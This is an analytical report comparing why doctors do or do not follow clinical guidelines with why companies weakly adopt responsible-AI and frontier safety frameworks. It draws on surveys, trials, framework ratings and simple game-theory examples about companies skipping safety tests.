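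Adherence was almost as low (52%) for the stroke guideline's recommendation to give patients and their carers practical information about living with the long-term effects. The most common barrier here was lack of time, which 53% of GPs reported. Training would do little for these GPs, who would need longer appointments or a nurse to take over some of the work.

The two Dutch studies' findings on knowledge gaps seem to conflict. Gaps in knowledge affected 46% of the recommendations in the focus groups, but in the survey an average of only 9% of GPs said they didn't know a recommendation well. Lugtenberg and colleagues suggest that discussions go deeper than questionnaires. Some of the difference may also arise because the first figure counts recommendations and the second counts doctors. If 9% of GPs don't know a recommendation well, a group of seven, the average focus group size, has a 48%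 chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.91⁷ ≈ 0.48).

### Newer evidence from Germany

The Dutch GPs had an unusually simple system, in which their own professional college wrote the national guidelines. German doctors get guidelines from several medical societies, which sometimes give conflicting advice on the same topic. Conflicting advice is one of 138 barriers that *Barriers and facilitators of adherence to clinical practice guidelines in Germany* (Shehu, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) found in 24 studies published since 2011. The paper sorts the barriers with the Theoretical Domains Framework, a checklist of 14 categories drawn from 33 theories of behavior change.

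The largest category was the doctor's surroundings and resources, with 39 barriers. Ten studies reported lack of time, and others described poor cooperation between professions or treatments that insurers didn't fully cover. Beliefs about consequences accounted for 23 barriers, such as the view that a guideline contradicts the doctor's own experience. Lack of knowledge accounted for only 10. Shehu and colleagues also had to add a category for the guidelines themselves, which held another 24 barriers, including being too long or not relevant enough to everyday practice.

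These numbers count entries on a list, so they don't reliably rank the barriers. A broad category such as surroundings and resources will collect more entries than a narrow one. All the surveys also had a high risk of bias from doctors who didn't reply. Still, *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Almazrou, Alfaifi and colleagues, 2020) also found, in 15 studies from the Middle East and North Africa, that the most common barriers were practical ones such as lack of time, resources and training. Doctors in such different health systems are probably not all wrong about this.

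### Two tools for diagnosing barriers

Researchers have also developed tools for identifying the barriers to a particular recommendation. One of the Dutch recommendations, for example, concerns patients with a red eye who probably have infectious conjunctivitis but no alarming symptoms, such as pain or impaired vision. If the symptoms have lasted less than three days or cause little discomfort, antibiotics are unnecessary and the GP can wait and see. In the survey, 76% of GPs said that this was hard to reconcile with what patients wanted. In the focus groups, one GP said that patients often telephone for a prescription and speak to the practice assistant, who believes that they always need one.

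Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West introduced the COM-B model in 2011. In this model, a behavior (B) requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Capability means having the necessary knowledge and skills. Opportunity covers everything outside the person, including time, equipment and what other people expect. Motivation includes habits and emotions as well as deliberate decisions. The table applies the model to the GP and the assistant separately. Some entries, such as the short appointment, are plausible guesses that a practice would need to check.

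| | GP | Practice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can recognise alarming symptoms and explain why it is safe to wait | May not know when antibiotics are unnecessary, and has no training in examining eyes |
| Opportunity | Has a short appointment with a patient who expects antibiotics | Can't see the eye, and is speaking to someone who has called to ask for a prescription |
| Motivation | Wants to prescribe fewer antibiotics | Believes that a prescription is always necessary |

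A course on eye infections would teach this GP little but might help the assistant. The GP would probably benefit more from a patient leaflet explaining why most patients can wait. Anyone using COM-B therefore has to specify whose behavior needs to change, which is easy to forget when the guideline is addressed to doctors.

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) takes in the whole organisation. Laura Damschroder and colleagues published it in 2009 and revised it in 2022 after feedback from users. It has five domains:

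- **Innovation** is the practice that people are supposed to take up. Waiting costs nothing and needs no equipment, but the recommendation says only that the GP "could" consider it, and such wording can itself affect whether doctors follow advice.
- **Outer setting** is the world around the organisation. Local patients may be used to getting antibiotics, and a nursery might refuse to take a child back without treatment.
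- **Inner setting** is the organisation itself. In this practice, telephone requests go to the assistant, and perhaps no rule requires a GP to review them.
- **Individuals** are the people involved, here the GP, the assistant and the patient. The 2022 revision describes them by their needs and by the three parts of COM-B, so the two tools can be used together.
- **Implementation process** is what the organisation does to bring about the change. The practice might have discussed the guideline at a meeting of GPs without inviting the assistant, or never have counted its prescriptions.

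COM-B is quicker to use and describes one person's behavior more clearly, but CFIR is more likely to uncover a problem like the telephone routine, which a questionnaire for GPs could easily miss.

### Do the reported barriers cause the failure?

Neither tool can show which barrier causes the unnecessary prescriptions, so a practice could fill in every heading and still fix the wrong problem. Most research on barriers has the same weakness, because it relies on what doctors say and seldom checks which barrier changes what they do. Cabana and colleagues acknowledged that perceived barriers may not match real ones. Doctors may find it more comfortable to blame their patients than their own habits. Surveys with fixed questions also miss anything the researchers didn't think to ask about. For example, none of the studies Cabana and colleagues reviewed had specifically investigated fear of standing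 out.

The red-eye survey shows that a common complaint can be misleading. In the survey, 76% of GPs named patients' preferences as a barrier to one of the guideline's three recommendations. Reported adherence averaged 83% across the three and varied so little that the figure for that one can't be much below 79%. More than half of the GPs must therefore have reported the barrier and also said they followed the advice. Pressure from patients may make the advice unpleasant to follow without stopping most GPs from following it.

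A more recent survey of GPs about eczema, *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline*, also found that the most common complaint was a poor predictor of adherence. On average, 66% of GPs named patients' behavior as a barrier to a given recommendation, but adherence was most closely related to the GPs' own knowledge and attitudes and to faults in the guideline. In *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, doctors complained of a lack of organizational support and resources, yet 76% said they used the guideline regularly.

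The best reply is that a list of barriers is only the start of a diagnosis. Cabana and colleagues call theirs a "differential diagnosis", the list of possible causes that a doctor draws up before ordering tests. Such a list is useful if it includes the real cause, even if it doesn't show which one that is. Across the 16 recommendations in the Dutch survey, GPs also reported lower adherence where they reported more barriers (a correlation of −0.82, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same GPs answered both sets of questions, and people who don't follow advice have a reason to report obstacles. But their reports of adherence may be fairly accurate. Lugtenberg and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical records from 195 Dutch GPs that found overall adherence of about 74%, close to the 77% in their own survey, although the two covered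 different sets of recommendations.

Researchers can find out whether a barrier matters by removing it and seeing whether clinicians change what they do. For example, some practices could require a GP to review every telephone request for eye antibiotics while similar practices carried on as before, and researchers could compare prescription numbers after a few months. Trials of strategies matched to barriers apply the same idea on a larger scale.

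## Do the same barriers explain weak adoption of AI frameworks?

The same barriers largely explain weak adoption of AI frameworks. People who build and manage AI systems report gaps in knowledge, weak motivation, and shortages of time and money, much as doctors do. Two further problems look bigger in AI companies than in a GP's practice. The people who find a risk often can't act on it, and a company that takes precautions may lose business to one that doesn't.

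The evidence is weaker than in medicine. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues call for studies inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The findings therefore apply better to ordinary technology companies than to the few that write frontier safety frameworks.

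The survey of business leaders by Stanford's AI Index team and McKinsey gives the best figures on how common each barrier is. Respondents could name more than one main obstacle to responsible AI measures.

| Main obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
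| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

Nearly every figure rose in the same year that the share of organisations without a responsible AI policy fell by more than half, according to Stanford HAI. Companies may discover some obstacles only when they try to carry out a policy. The list doesn't include competition, so these figures can't show whether it matters.

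### Knowledge

Doctors seldom name lack of knowledge as their main barrier, but business leaders rank it first, probably because "knowledge" covers much more in AI. A doctor who hears about a new vaccine already knows how to give an injection, but an engineer who has to test a model for fairness may need to learn some statistics first.

More than 120 of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even staff assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise. Some developers tried to prevent a model from discriminating by sex by deleting the sex column, although other data, such as job titles, can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited their system. Both groups had adopted a practice but carried it out with poor fidelity.

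Awareness has improved, at least in the companies that researchers study. Before 2023, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, but more recent interviewees usually have. Small businesses often still lack this awareness. In June 2025, KVK, the Dutch chamber of commerce, surveyed 651 entrepreneurs about the EU's AI Act, which had been in force since the previous year. Half did not know of the law, 7% were well informed, and only 2–3% were preparing for it.

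Lack of awareness explains only part of the inaction. Of the half who knew of the law, at most 6% were preparing for it. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 44% expected the law to affect them, but hardly any had acted. Some of this inaction is reasonable because, according to KVK, a small firm using a tool like ChatGPT usually has only minor obligations. But four in ten entrepreneurs didn't know whether the law would affect them, so they can't have decided on good grounds to do nothing.

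People who know a framework well may still not know what to do with it. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 professionals and academic advisers in Switzerland. One described a proliferation of principles and manifestos, then asked, "But what does it mean in your daily work?" More than 100 of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed contain similar complaints.

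### Motivation

Guidance and training may achieve little if staff see no reason to use them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed 15 meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had produced templates with step-by-step instructions and coached data scientists in using them, but the data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and a developer said she would use the templates only if they were mandatory. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, he or she immediately said there were none.

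This case covers a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they couldn't record the meetings. But it separates two barriers that surveys tend to mix up. The organisation had supplied the knowledge and support, and most of its data scientists still did the minimum.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change motivation directly, which few researchers in this field have done. They used a language model to write short stories in which a participant's own system causes serious, unexpected harm. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs neglects the lift a disabled employee depends on, because so few people use it. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. This suggests that indifference was a cause of the shallow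 work and that managers can reduce it. But the trial didn't follow participants back to their jobs, so it can't show whether any built a safer product.

Developers may also doubt that precautions achieve anything, like the doctors who advise smokers to quit and rarely see the benefit. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that clinicians often see the effects of their decisions quickly, whereas developers may never learn the effects of theirs. The problem is worst for catastrophic risks, because the people who run a test that prevents a disaster see only a delayed release.

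Business leaders have at least one selfish reason to follow AI safety frameworks. In the AI Index survey, 62% named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to the full use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A company that can't use a profitable product until it trusts the product has a motive to follow a framework, at least for risks to the company itself.

### Authority

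A doctor who decides to follow a guideline can usually do so with the next patient, but an engineer who finds a serious flaw normally has to persuade someone else to delay the product. This complaint was already common when Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. The practitioners described unclear accountability and misaligned incentives in companies that reacted only to outside pressure. Participants in a workshop on the early findings recommended giving veto power to people at several levels of a company.

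Companies have since made responsibility clearer, at least on paper. In the AI Index survey, the share of organisations with no function primarily responsible for AI governance fell from 9% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, and 17% now give the job to specialised AI governance staff. But such staff don't necessarily have much power. Viganò and colleagues found that Swiss organisations often spread responsibility across legal, IT and other teams, with little involvement from top management.

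Surveys and interviews seem to disagree about how often leadership support is lacking. Only 14% of business leaders named lack of executive support as a main obstacle, but nearly all the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed mention weak organisational support. The most likely explanation is that the survey respondents were leaders, some of whom were in effect rating themselves, while the interviewers mostly spoke to people in less senior roles, so the 14% is probably too low. The interviews may overstate the problem, since people who volunteer to discuss responsible AI tend to want more of it.

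Simons and Broniatowski offer a more precise account of how authority might matter, using their simulated consumer lender. They gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the NIST framework and had it answer as one of four people: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of a single AI system. Each role faced three hard cases:

- a borderline loan refusal with a weak justification;
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group;
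- staff who had drifted into relying too heavily on the system.

Each case came in two versions, one for the conventional loan-risk model and one for the AI assistant. Five responses to every combination gave 120 in total (4 × 2 × 3 × 5), and a language model scored them.

All 120 responses got full marks for applying the framework within the assigned role and for identifying who was responsible for what. They differed in their link to authority and their governance value. For a strong link to authority, a response had to get the warning to somebody who could change something and the decision back to the people who would carry it out. A response had governance value if it improved the organisation's ability to notice, decide on or correct a problem.

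| Simulated role | Strong link to authority | Governance value |
|---|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Only 22 of the 120 responses described a plausible way to reduce the risk, 17 for the conventional model and 5 for the assistant. The conventional model has scores and thresholds that someone can monitor and adjust. With the assistant, much of the risk comes from how staff use its suggestions, so it is harder to say what to correct. In the case where staff relied too heavily on the assistant, none of the 20 responses described a plausible way to reduce the risk, though most described the system well enough to show where the problem was.

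Language models played and scored the roles, so this is only a hypothesis about real organisations. Part of it also follows from the study's design. All 30 executive responses were strongly linked to authority, which is unsurprising because a simulated executive already has it. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reason better. The scoring rules also required a response to have governance value before it could count as reducing risk.

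The simulated middle managers understood the framework and knew who was in charge, but still produced a workable route to a decision only a fifth of the time. Real managers know less about their organisations than these simulated ones did, so they might do worse, though they can also call a colleague or complain. A company could test the hypothesis by counting how many of its testers' last 50 warnings reached someone with the power to delay a release.

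### Resources

Cost was the most frequent problem in the Swiss interviews. Companies often had no budget for responsible AI, or expected to finish the work in a few weeks. One interviewee also raised an indirect cost, saying that checks might make a project unviable and that a manager who badly wanted the project could look for ways around them.

The shortage affects small companies most. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up where one governance officer had been translating legal requirements for engineers almost alone. The researchers held a workshop to share the work, which made the officer's work more visible but gave no one more time to do it. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competed with improving the product for limited time and resources.

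Lack of money is a less convincing explanation at the largest companies. Among organisations with annual revenues of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Yet Deng and colleagues found that staff in large companies also complained of understaffed teams and of having to fit their evaluations into product teams' timetables. A company that allows only three days for safety testing has usually chosen that limit, whereas a GP can't lengthen the day. In such companies, a shortage of resources often results from weak motivation or authority higher up, and a quicker test might lead managers to allow less time for it.

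### Outside pressure

Regulation can encourage companies to act or give them a reason to wait. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often used the threat of regulation to persuade their managers, and some companies wrote policies and hired staff before a law took effect. European practitioners often traced their awareness of responsible AI to the EU's data protection law. But Swiss interviewees in 2024 didn't know whether they would have to comply with the EU's AI Act or a Swiss equivalent, and one described a national habit of waiting to see what others do. These findings are compatible if companies prepare for a law when they can roughly predict its requirements and otherwise wait.

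Customers have a similar effect. Some teams got more support for making their systems explainable after customers asked for it, much as parents persuaded some American doctors to give a vaccine the doctors had doubts about. This pressure works only for qualities that customers notice and want, and few customers will ask whether a chatbot could help someone else make a weapon.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies already have reasons to make safe products, including liability for accidents and the higher price that a reliable system can command. But when rivals are racing to release similar products, each may invest less in safety than it would without competition.

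An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Companies A and B are about to release rival models, and each expects a profit of 10. Testing for dangerous capabilities costs 1. If only one company tests, it releases late and loses customers worth 3 to the other. Each company that skips the tests makes an industry-wide scandal more likely, which costs each company 2 on average.

| | B tests | B skips |
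|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 4, B earns 11 |
| **A skips** | A earns 11, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A earns 2 more by skipping the tests, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both skip and each earns 6, although each would have earned 9 if both had tested. They skip because they are competing for customers. Without that competition, a company that skipped would save 1 and lose 2, so both would test.

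In this example, both companies know about the safeguard and agree that it is worthwhile, so training and clearer guidance would not change their decisions. A penalty of more than 2 for skipping would solve the problem, as would customers who cared enough about testing to wait for it. The table leaves out harm to the public, which could be far larger than the companies' losses without affecting either company's decision.

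*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses a more hopeful model, in which things go wrong only if too few members of a group follow a norm. Suppose again that there are two companies with 10 each and that following the norm costs 1, but that each company loses 3 on average unless both follow it. If both follow it, each keeps 9. If only one does, it keeps 6 and the other keeps 7. If neither does, each keeps 7. A company now does best by following the norm if it expects its rival to, and by ignoring it otherwise. In a large group, one member's choice seldom decides the outcome, so each member has less reason to follow the norm. LaCroix and Mohseni ran simulations with groups of up to 20 and concluded that cooperation is most likely in small groups, when it costs little and members think the risk of failure is high.

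There are few frontier developers, which should help. But each needs some assurance about what the others are doing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that no mechanism can reliably confirm that companies' safety claims are accurate. The model also assumes that group members suffer the losses themselves, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on other people.

Neither model uses data from real developers. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests for biological risks, which is some evidence against the bleaker model. Companies also face the same rivals at every release and have reputations to protect, and a one-off game includes neither factor. Still, some frontier safety frameworks allow a developer to relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similar AI model without one, so the companies that wrote them evidently take the problem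 seriously.

### How far does the comparison with medicine hold?

Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that help doctors apply ethical principles: a shared aim with a duty to the patient, a long professional tradition, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Part of this argument is out of date, since the EU now has an AI law and companies have tried many methods. But even with all four advantages, doctors often fail to follow guidelines they know and accept, so we should expect a large gap between endorsement and practice at AI companies too. Predictions about where that gap lies and how to close it depend on four differences between medicine and AI development.

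Frontier developers often write the rules they must follow. This should reduce ignorance and disagreement among the people who write them, but not necessarily among other staff. Dutch GPs often disagreed with guidelines from their own professional college, and a frontier company's testers and product managers may feel just as little attachment to what its policy team wrote. The assumption that following guidance more often means better practice doesn't carry over from medicine, because a company, unlike a GP following a national guideline, can improve its adherence by promising less.

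Most of the harm from an unsafe frontier model would fall on outsiders. Medicine has some of the same problem, because unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria that may infect someone else. Most Dutch GPs said they followed the advice on red eye despite pressure from patients, so people can accept some inconvenience for the sake of strangers. But the GPs had the support of professional norms and little money at stake. Practical barriers such as lack of time should matter in AI as they do in medicine. Evidence that a safeguard works is less likely to persuade a company than a doctor, since the company pays for the safeguard and other people get most of the benefit. The prediction from medicine holds up much better for a hospital that uses AI on its own patients.

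The small number of frontier developers makes averages less useful. If 80% of doctors give a vaccine, most children get it, but if four of five frontier developers test for biological risks, the fifth could still release a model that causes a disaster. Percentages from surveys of hundreds of doctors are also a poor guide to what five companies will do, because one new chief executive could change the result. The medical approach of looking for the barriers to each recommendation still works, and may be easier with so few organisations to examine. The problem with averages hardly affects general frameworks such as NIST's, which have thousands of potential users.

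AI also changes faster than most medical practice. A doctor who learns a vaccination schedule can follow it for years, helped by habit. An AI tester may have to learn new methods with each generation of models, so training that would permanently remove a knowledge barrier in medicine may remove it only briefly in AI. The rise in reported knowledge gaps from 51% to 59% is consistent with this, although companies may also have become more honest or more ambitious. In the simulated lender, the NIST framework fully fitted the older type of system in all 60 responses, but the newer assistant in only 33 of 60. If real organisations have the same trouble, staff who followed the framework well with one system could struggle with the next one their employer buys.

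## Which features of written guidance make it more likely to be followed?

Doctors are more likely to follow advice that is clear, uncontroversial and close to what they already do. Guideline writers can fix unclear wording before publication, though they can't give doctors longer appointments. It is less certain that clearer wording changes behavior. In a randomised trial of American doctors, it modestly improved their decisions. Researchers have hardly tested whether it helps with AI safety frameworks, many of which are very vague.

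### What Dutch doctors followed

Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, studied 47 recommendations from ten Dutch national guidelines. For three months, 61 GPs filled in a form after each consultation to which one of the guidelines applied, recording 12,880 decisions. Four of the researchers judged whether each recommendation had features such as being vague or requiring new skills. The GPs followed the recommendations in 61% of decisions.

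| Feature of the recommendation | Followed when it had the feature | Followed when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Vague | 36% | 67% |
| Required a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

Clarity made a difference of 31 percentage points in how often guidance was followed, compared with 14 for evidence, although a committee still needs evidence to know whether its advice is correct.

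The record of what the GPs did is fairly reliable. They reported their own decisions, but an independent observer who watched four of them at work mostly agreed with their forms. The judgments about the recommendations are less reliable. The four raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) and had to settle some scores in a meeting. They dropped one feature because they had interpreted it differently.

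The best predictors of whether GPs followed a recommendation were whether it was controversial, whether it was vague and whether it required a change of routine. Together, these features explained only 17% of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between doctors, their patients and their workplaces.

### Was it the wording?

The Dutch study can't show that vague wording caused doctors to ignore advice, because the vague and clear recommendations were about different things. A committee may write vaguely because the evidence is weak or its members disagree, and doctors might ignore such advice even if it were worded clearly. Clear advice may also be easier to write when most doctors already follow it. Grol and colleagues suspected that some of their recommendations described what GPs were prepared to do anyway.

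The 12,880 decisions also concern only 47 recommendations, and the vague ones account for 18% of the decisions, so a few unusual recommendations could have strongly affected the result. Grol and colleagues acknowledge that only controlled trials could establish the cause.

*Are Nonspecific Practice Guidelines Potentially Harmful?* (Shekelle, Kravitz and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial of guidelines on electrical tests of nerves and muscles for patients with low back pain. The researchers randomly assigned American doctors to receive a specific guideline, a less specific one with similar content, or no guideline. The doctors then decided whether to order the tests for patients described in 12 written cases.

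| | No guideline | Less specific guideline | Specific guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered tests when appropriate | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Ordered tests when inappropriate | 32% | 32% | 26% |

Doctors with the specific guideline made better decisions than those with the vague one in both kinds of case. The vague guideline seems to have been worse than no guideline, since doctors who read it ordered fewer of the tests that patients needed. But the differences between the two versions were only 8 and 6 points, compared with 31 points between clear and vague advice in the Netherlands, so much of the Dutch gap may have had causes other than wording. The comparison is rough because the American doctors were responding to cases on paper with the guideline in front of them.

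Few randomised trials have tested which features of written guidance make people more likely to follow it. The 2011 review *How can we improve guideline use?* found 18 studies of the features that encourage doctors to use guidelines, and only one was a randomised trial. Another review, *Attributes of clinical guidelines and association with uptake*, found nine studies that tested whether a guideline's features affected its use and 119 that discussed the question without testing it.

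Michie and Johnston were therefore too confident when they wrote in *Changing clinical behaviour by making guidelines specific* (2004) that "ample evidence" supported rewriting guidelines as the simplest and most cost-effective way to get them used. They cite an overview of 41 systematic reviews, but by their own account none of the studies in it had tested a change of wording. Their evidence is the Dutch figures and psychological research suggesting that people remember concrete statements better and are more likely to act on an intention if they have a specific plan. Still, rewriting a sentence takes so little effort that even a small improvement would justify it.

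Their practical advice is to specify who should do what, and when, where and how. They tried this on the first guideline from the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which covered schizophrenia. Filling in only the "who" and the "what" exposed two gaps. It was unclear whether staff should encourage patients to attend a day hospital or just offer it, and whether every patient should receive long-acting injections. The committee had to decide what it meant before an editor could fix the wording.

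### Checking a draft

Several research groups have built tools for finding these gaps before publication. *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* (Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) presents a list of 31 questions, most of which a team answers separately for each recommendation. The two most important groups of questions concern whether a reader can tell when the advice applies (decidability) and what to do (executability). If a reader can't tell either of these, Shiffman and colleagues do not consider the recommendation ready for use.

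They tried the tool on a draft American guideline for children with fluid behind the eardrum. One recommendation was to record certain findings at the "initial assessment", but a doctor who sees the same child repeatedly may not know which visit that is. Elsewhere, the draft called for recording the same findings at every visit. The published guideline specified each assessment and clarified terms such as "when necessary". The review also found problems that rewording could not fix. For example, many doctors would need new equipment and skills, and parents might still expect antibiotics.

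Later tools cover more than wording. *The Guideline Implementability Decision Excellence Model (GUIDE-M)* (Brouwers, Makarski and colleagues, 2015) presents a general model of what makes a guideline usable, covering who writes it, how they decide on the content and how they communicate it. The part about content led to AGREE-REX (Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues, 2020), a tool for assessing the quality of guideline recommendations. Its users rate matters such as the evidence, local resources, and whether the guideline's writers considered what doctors and patients value.

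In a test of AGREE-REX, 322 people rated 161 guidelines, with two raters per guideline. Their scores barely correlated (0.10) with separate ratings of how clearly the guidelines presented their advice. Apparently, a committee can write very clear advice that doesn't suit its intended users. The raters also disagreed a good deal, so a single person's score means little. The reliability of an average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with two raters and an estimated 0.69 with five.

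*The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, a newer tool from Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2022), deals only with communication. One of its instructions is to keep checklists to five to seven items. Gupta and colleagues compared GLAFI with seven existing tools and found that those tools had usable instructions for only 14 of its 44 items.

The studies that introduced GLIA, AGREE-REX and GLAFI did not test whether clinicians follow higher-scoring guidelines more often. The tools are useful for finding faults in a draft, but a good score is not evidence that people will follow the guidance.

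### How clear are frontier safety frameworks?

Companies' early statements about AI were mostly broad principles. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) quotes examples such as Google's "Be socially beneficial", which engineers could interpret in many ways. Frontier safety frameworks are far more detailed, but many of their main commitments are still vague.

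Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI produced the most detailed assessment of these texts, scoring 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, such as whether the company defines the greatest risk it will accept. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored highest overall (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), and Cohere scored lowest (8%). The median was 18%.

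| Area | Median company | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop their methods. The last column is a fairer test because it shows what a company would score if it copied the best wording from its competitors on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. The gap is largest for governance, where companies could borrow well-established arrangements such as internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best wording scores only 39%, perhaps because nobody has a good method yet.

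Many of the frameworks would fail GLIA's test of decidability. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. No company scored above 50% for promises to halt development when safeguards fall short. Four scored 50%, including xAI, which says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

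Some companies have made parts of their frameworks precise. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Naver, which scored only 10% overall, promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

The evidence on decision makers is more mixed. Ten companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42 has a board and identifies its members by job title. But OpenAI assigns final decisions to its "Leadership", and Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function", so an employee with a worrying test result can't tell from that phrase whom to call. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive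 in charge of risk. Naming a decision maker also achieves little if that person can accept any level of risk.

These scores measure what the frameworks say, not what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, considers companies' wider safety work and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues, who read only the frameworks, put Meta slightly ahead (21% to 20%). They note that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them. They also score only whether a commitment is present, so a company could get credit for a clear threshold that is far too high.

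There are two further reasons to be cautious about these scores. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Rewriting a vague commitment

Michie and Johnston's method also works on a frontier framework. Suppose a company has written, "If tests reveal a dangerous capability, we may consider pausing as appropriate." The details in the last column below are invented, but a real company would have to supply the same kinds of details.

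| Part | Unclear in the original | Rewritten commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who decides | The chief safety officer, or a named deputy |
| Trigger | Which test, and how bad a result | Novices using the model complete at least 20% more steps of a biological weapons exercise than novices using only the internet |
| Action | Whether to pause training, release or use by staff | Stop training the model and block all access to it, except for safety tests |
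| Deadline | When to act | Within 24 hours of the result |
| Record | What evidence to keep | A signed log of the result, the time of the pause and the reasons for any restart, sent to the board and an outside auditor within seven days |

Unlike the original promise, the new one is possible to break, so an auditor can measure adherence.

As with the schizophrenia guideline, the rewriting also forces somebody to settle arguments the company may have been avoiding. The head of product, for example, might have assumed that "pausing" meant delaying the launch, while the safety team thought it meant stopping training.

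A frontier developer writes rules for itself, so it has more reason than a medical committee to leave such questions open. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and a precise promise is easier to violate. So some of the vagueness is probably deliberate, and a guide to clear writing won't remove it.

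Even a clearly worded promise to pause would be controversial within the company and would disrupt established routines, the other two features that Dutch GPs resisted. The Dutch results suggest that a company should therefore expect trouble following such a promise.

### Experiments with AI developers

AI researchers have seldom tested how the design of guidance affects behavior. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing written guidance. It examines model cards, short documents that describe what an AI model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and what ethical problems it raises. Many developers call their documentation a model card, but most of the published cards the researchers examined lacked much of the recommended content.

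DocML is a tool that displays the recommended headings for a model card beside a developer's code. It explains each heading, links to good examples and warns users about empty sections before they export the card. In a test of the tool, 16 people with experience of building models each tried to improve an incomplete card, and eight of them were randomly chosen to use DocML. Three of those eight added something about ethics, and none of the other eight did.

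Everyone in the experiment had just learned about model cards, so knowing the recommended content was not enough to make the group without the tool write about ethics. But the result could easily be luck. If the same three people would have written about ethics with or without the tool, there was a one in ten chance that all three would end up in the group that had it.

The additions were also modest. They mostly noted that the model used information on race and ethnicity, though one participant discussed its effects on particular groups. The tool did not make the cards more accurate either. The researchers had planted three errors in the original card, and participants with the tool corrected nine errors between them, compared with ten in the other group.

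Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that an hour-long laboratory study shows little about how prompts affect ordinary work. Prompts may do little for people who think the task is pointless, like the data scientists who ignored their templates in the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed.

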